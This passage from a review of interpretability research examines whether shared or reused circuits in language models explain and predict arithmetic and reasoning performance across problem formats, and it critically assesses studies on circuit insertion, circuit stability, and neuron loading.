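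Wang and colleagues next used the union to guide training. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional weights in each layer. Their version gives more of these weights to the five layers whose circuit connections change most during fine-tuning.

| How they chose the five layers | Accuracy on two-step problems |
|---|---|
| From the two-step circuit | 67.2% |
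| From the union | 65.5% |
| At random | 62.3% |

All three versions train the same number of weights, so this comparison controls for size. Choosing the layers from the union improved accuracy by 3.2 percentage points over choosing them at random. It also did slightly better than ordinary LoRA, which scored 64.7% with more than twice as many trainable weights.

The paper concludes that combined circuits can effectively represent the circuit for a compositional task. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the union helps identify which layers to train, and many different circuits could identify the same five layers. The paper also never tests the union by itself on two-step problems, so it is unknown whether it can solve any. Before fine-tuning, even the whole model got only 0.9% of them right.

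### An addition circuit inside a new model

Another approach is to train a new model around a circuit that researchers already understand. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers to add numbers with up to ten digits. They worked out the algorithm the models used, checked it on known difficult cases, and required no more than one error in a million sums.

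The hardest cases are sums such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry passes through every digit. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it must work out the carries before it writes the first digit. It sorts each pair of digits into one of three types. A pair that adds up to 10 or more always produces a carry, a pair that adds up to 9 produces one only if it receives one, and a pair with a smaller sum never does. Combining these types from right to left gives all the carries.

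The researchers copied the trained weights into a model that was usually larger and otherwise untrained, then trained the whole model on a mix of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The resulting models made at most about ten errors per million questions. To see what these models had reused, they ablated one node (a component at one position) at a time. One model used 96 nodes, 48 of them from the addition model.

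| Type of question | Inserted nodes used (of 48) | Other nodes used (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 29 | 24 |

Many inserted nodes therefore gained a second function. Nodes that had added pairs of digits now also subtracted them, and some that had detected carries also detected borrows. Quirke and colleagues had not fully worked out the algorithm, but they suggest that these nodes produce the results for every type of question at once, and that later parts of the model select the right result using the operator and the sign of the answer.

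The bias toward inserted nodes is clear for addition but small for subtraction with a negative answer, which used 60% of the inserted nodes and 50% of the others. The inserted circuit also had to change during training, since accuracy fell when the researchers restored its original weights every 100 steps. In a later version of the paper, one six-digit model made 8 subtraction errors per million when they restored only the attention heads, while another made 3,120 when they restored the MLP blocks too. The two models had slightly different designs, but the gap suggests that the heads were easier to reuse unchanged than the MLP blocks.

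The later version also includes models trained on both operations without an inserted circuit, which are the controls needed to test whether insertion improves accuracy. Quirke and colleagues trained two six-digit models with the same number of layers and heads, the same random seed and the same number of training steps. The model with the inserted circuit made no errors in a million questions of either kind, and the one without it made a single addition error. With eleven digits, the model with the inserted circuit made 11,066 addition errors per million questions, while the one without it made none, although the model with the circuit had slightly less training.

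Insertion therefore did not consistently improve accuracy. Its main advantage is that researchers know what many of the parts did before training, which makes the new model easier to interpret. A model trained from scratch on addition and subtraction might share just as many nodes between the two. Counting the shared nodes in matched models with and without the inserted circuit would show whether insertion increases sharing.

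## Whether shared circuits predict correct answers on new forms of a problem

Language models often solve a problem in one form and fail when it is written differently. If a model has a circuit for addition, it should do better on an unfamiliar form when that form activates the circuit. Researchers could then look inside the model to predict which new problems it will get wrong, without testing it on every variation.

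### Circuit stability and equivalence

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines a measure of whether a model handles all versions of a task alike. A task is a probability distribution over questions and their answers. Dividing the questions into groups, for example by the number of digits in a sum, gives subtasks. Sun scores every edge in the model on each subtask instead of choosing which edges belong to the circuit, and calls the full set of scores a soft circuit:

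*c*(*e*) = average of [*L*(model without *e*) − *L*(model)]

*L* measures the model's performance on a question, so *c*(*e*) is how much performance changes when edge *e* is removed. Sun estimates these scores with EAP-IG.

The similarity of two soft circuits, *K*, is their rank correlation. It is 1 if both subtasks put the edges in the same order of importance and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The soft circuits for subtasks *s* and *s*′ are α-equivalent if

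*K*(*c*ₛ, *c*ₛ′) ≥ α

Stability describes the whole task. A model is ε-circuit stable if

min over divisions *S* of (average of *K*(*c*ₛ, *c*ₛ′) over pairs of subtasks in *S*) > ε

The average gives more weight to common subtasks, and the minimum covers every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers. Suppose the average similarity is 0.7 when we divide sums by length and 0.5 when we divide them by whether they need a carry. The minimum is 0.5, so the model is stable for any ε below 0.5.

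This measure is based on edges between attention heads and MLP blocks, so it can't be used to determine whether two different sets of edges carry out the same procedure. Sun considers this an advantage, arguing that a model with duplicate mechanisms should generalise less well. A more practical concern is that the ranking includes tens of thousands of edges, most of which probably matter little to the task.

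### Addition, logic and sports

Sun first studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, using 64 subtasks in which each number had one to eight digits. With α at 0.4, all the subtasks formed one group. At 0.6, they split into about five groups, mainly by which number was longer and by how much.

Addition problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number, even though order doesn't change the sum. The model got 70% right when a six-digit number came before a two-digit one, and 47% when the two-digit number came first. It got 67% right with two six-digit numbers but only 22% when the second number had seven digits, which put the problems in a different group.

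However, accuracy also drops sharply within a group, for example from 48% for sums of two seven-digit numbers to 22% for sums of two eight-digit numbers. Sun expects accuracy to decline smoothly within a group as errors accumulate. A curve fitted to the equal-length sums explained more than 99% of the variance, but it has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only eight points. Correlating circuit similarity with the difference in accuracy across all 2,016 pairs of subtasks would be a more direct test.

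The second study tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on evaluating logical expressions such as "not (True)". When an expression contains only "not", adding parentheses never changes the answer, so a model that understands the rule should use the same circuit with or without them. Phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits in the two cases, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses.

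In expressions that also contain "and" or "or", parentheses can change the answer. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, but its performance changed little. Sun concludes that stability is desirable only when the versions of a task should be solved the same way. This makes stability harder to use as a predictor, because the model used different circuits both when it failed and when it succeeded. A general procedure for evaluating expressions could also handle both kinds with a single circuit.

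The third study tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements were plausible. For example, "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is implausible because Cazorla plays soccer. Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy and circuit stability in both models.

This is weaker evidence that reasoning makes a model more consistent, because Sun's five groups of questions are random samples of the same task. Sun acknowledges that the similarity between the groups' circuits partly measures sampling variation. Méloux and colleagues found that an edge's effect varies widely between prompts even when measured by real patching, so circuits from different samples can differ by chance alone. Written reasoning also gives the search more tokens to average over, which might make the scores less variable.

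High similarity between random samples can also hide real differences. In GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues found that the circuits for individual subject-verb agreement prompts formed two groups by template, with almost no overlap between groups. Random samples of these prompts would each contain both templates, so their average circuits could look alike even though the model treats the templates differently.

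### Sums in digits and in words

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares the same arithmetic problems in four formats to predict success on individual problems. It covers 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each of the 2,000 problems adds or subtracts two or three numbers of two or three digits. Each problem appeared in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words, after one solved example in the same format.

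The researchers looked for circuits among MLP neurons at the last position of the prompt. They paired each prompt *x* with a version *x*′ that swaps plus and minus, such as "44 − 22 =", and recorded the model's own answers to both, *y* and *y*′. For any prompt *z*, they measured how strongly the model prefers *y* to *y*′:

*m*(*z*) = log P(*y* | *z*) − log P(*y*′ | *z*)

They rescaled this preference to a score *M* that is 0 on the swapped prompt and 1 on the original. As usual, each neuron's attribution score is the difference in its activity between the two prompts multiplied by the gradient of *M*, here taken on the swapped prompt. Using the model's own answers matters because the models are usually wrong in Italian, so scoring neurons against the right answer would pick out those that could produce it rather than those the model uses.

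The digit circuit is the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on problems written in digits. The researchers compared it with the top 1% in each of the other formats.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (*p* = 0.003) |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (*p* = 0.04) |
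| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (*p* = 0.10) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the neurons in each circuit are also in the other. Two random sets of the same size would have an overlap of only about 0.005. In every model, the formats with more overlap also had higher accuracy, though there were only three formats to rank.

The correlations are calculated across only 13 models, so they are imprecise, and the Italian result is not clearly different from the Spanish one. Accuracy near zero also leaves little variation to predict. A more capable model might have both higher accuracy and more overlap for other reasons, such as its size or training data.

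Overlap doesn't predict performance in every setting. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) compared circuits for 13 ways one statement can relate to another, such as giving its reason. Overlap between two circuits had no correlation (−0.007) with how faithful one was on the other's task. Each pair of circuits shared 80 to 120 of their 200 edges, which may be too narrow a range to reveal a relationship. When the researchers applied the circuits to a dataset with different genres of text, the correlation was 0.44.

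### Loading on the digit circuit

The most informative results from de Varda and colleagues compare problems within one model and format, which rules out differences between models or languages as an explanation. For each problem, they calculated its loading, the sum of the attribution scores of all the neurons in the digit circuit:

loading = Σ attribution(*i*) over neurons *i* in the digit circuit

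Suppose the circuit has three neurons whose activity differs by 2, 1 and −1 between the original and swapped prompts, with gradients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The loading is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.35. Because *M* rises by 1 between the two prompts, these neurons account for roughly 35% of the change in the model's preference.

Problems the model solved had higher loadings than those it failed, in every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers. The correlation between loading and correctness was significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlations were 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively.

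Accuracy was near zero at low loadings. It rose at higher loadings, but the outcome also became harder to predict. For example, if the model solves 2% of low-loading problems and half of high-loading ones, predicting failure is correct 98% of the time at low loadings, while either prediction is no better than a coin toss at high loadings. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model needs the digit circuit but can still fail for other reasons, such as misreading a number word.

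Part of the asymmetry reflects how often the models fail. Their median accuracy in Italian is 6.8%, so almost any useful signal would predict failure more reliably than success. Repeating the analysis on equal numbers of right and wrong answers would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

Llama-3.1-8B was tested on problems selected so that its accuracy was 80% in every format. The circuit from each format, not just the digit circuit, predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. We would expect this if all four formats draw on common neurons. Circuits found on number words predicted success on other number words best, so those formats may also share neurons for reading or writing words.

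The circuit has to come from problems the model can solve. A digit circuit found only on wrong answers had correlations of −0.05 to 0.11 with correctness in the other formats, compared with 0.30 to 0.38 for one found only on right answers. However, the wrong-answer circuit was probably noisier, because it came from 400 problems rather than 1,600.

### Probes and answer entropy

A circuit measurement is useful only if it adds information that simpler predictors lack. For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with two probes trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activity on 2,000 problems written in digits. They also measured the average log-probability of the model's answer and the model's entropy just before answering, which is how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens.

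All five predictors were put into one regression, and the explained variation was divided among them. Loading did at least as well as both probes, even though it needs no labels for right and wrong answers.

| Format | Variation attributed to loading | Variation attributed to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Entropy therefore predicted correct answers about as well as loading in English and clearly better in the other two languages. It is also easier to measure, since it takes one forward pass, while loading takes two forward passes, one backward pass and a suitable swapped version of each problem. Loading remained a significant predictor in all three languages after controlling for the other four predictors, so it provides some information that they don't.

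### Cause and correlation

Attribution scores are estimates, so de Varda and colleagues repeated the test with real patching in all 13 models. They patched the digit circuit's neurons from the original prompt into the swapped one and measured how much of the model's preference for its original answer returned. More of this preference returned on problems the model had solved. The correlation between recovery and correctness was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and significant in 32. It was much weaker for random neurons from the same layers.

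This confirms that the digit circuit influences the answer more when the answer is right, but it doesn't show that the greater influence makes the answer right. To show that, researchers would have to engage the circuit on a problem the model fails and see whether the model then succeeds.

Naganna and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Llama 3 models, with arithmetic written as symbols, computer code or word problems. They took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, then copied the activity of neurons shared by all three formats from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

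The repair is good evidence that the model can use the same late neurons for the failed format. But the researchers copied activity from layer 16 onwards, about where a probe could first read the answer in Llama-3-8B. The copied activity may therefore have carried an answer that the successful run had already computed. The original failure could have happened earlier, for example in how the model read the numbers.

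Familiarity with a format could also explain why loading and accuracy rise together. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested four large models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, on the same arithmetic in 20 less common numeral scripts. Accuracy fell by about 66–87% on average, depending on the model. The models could usually convert the unfamiliar numerals into ordinary digits when asked, so failure to recognise them doesn't fully explain the drop. Listing which numeral matched which digit improved accuracy the most.

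The familiarity and circuit explanations could both be correct. Training on many sums in English words might teach a model to send those sums to its addition circuit, which then produces the right answers. Or the training might improve accuracy in another way and increase loading only as a side effect. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could follow Reddy and colleagues' prompts by adding the list of digits, then check whether loading rises on the problems that the model newly solves.

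Problem difficulty could also affect both loadings and accuracy. Sums of two short numbers might have higher loadings and higher accuracy than sums of three long ones, and the regression didn't account for problem size. Comparing loadings only among problems of the same size would control for this.

De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why their method works or when it should fail. Their method identifies which neurons a problem engages but doesn't show what those neurons compute.

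### Checking what the circuit carries

Researchers who know part of a mechanism can test whether the model still carries the right signal on a new prompt. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with five tasks in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In indirect object identification, for example, the signal marks whether the answer is the first or second name. They copied this signal from a new prompt into several prompts that the model had solved, and checked whether the answers changed to the name in the marked position. If the answers changed this way, the method predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly.

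Each method's score is how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. When the names came from another language, checking the signal scored 0.997, compared with at most 0.77 for the model's confidence. Checking the signal was the best method on eight of ten such changes to the prompts. Its advantage was smaller on broad multiple-choice exams, where the only known part of the mechanism is how the model selects an option.

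A classifier can also use patterns in a circuit to detect errors whose mechanism is unknown, but those patterns may not carry over to other tasks. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect wrong reasoning steps from the structure of their attribution graphs. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, it scored 0.92 on arithmetic expressions, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. The classifier trained on those expressions scored only 0.57 on arithmetic word problems, below the 0.63 scored by a simple measure based on the model's output.

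When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before finishing the sum in parentheses. The classifier flagged the step, and the researchers traced the error to an unusually active multiplication feature. When they switched that feature off, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147.
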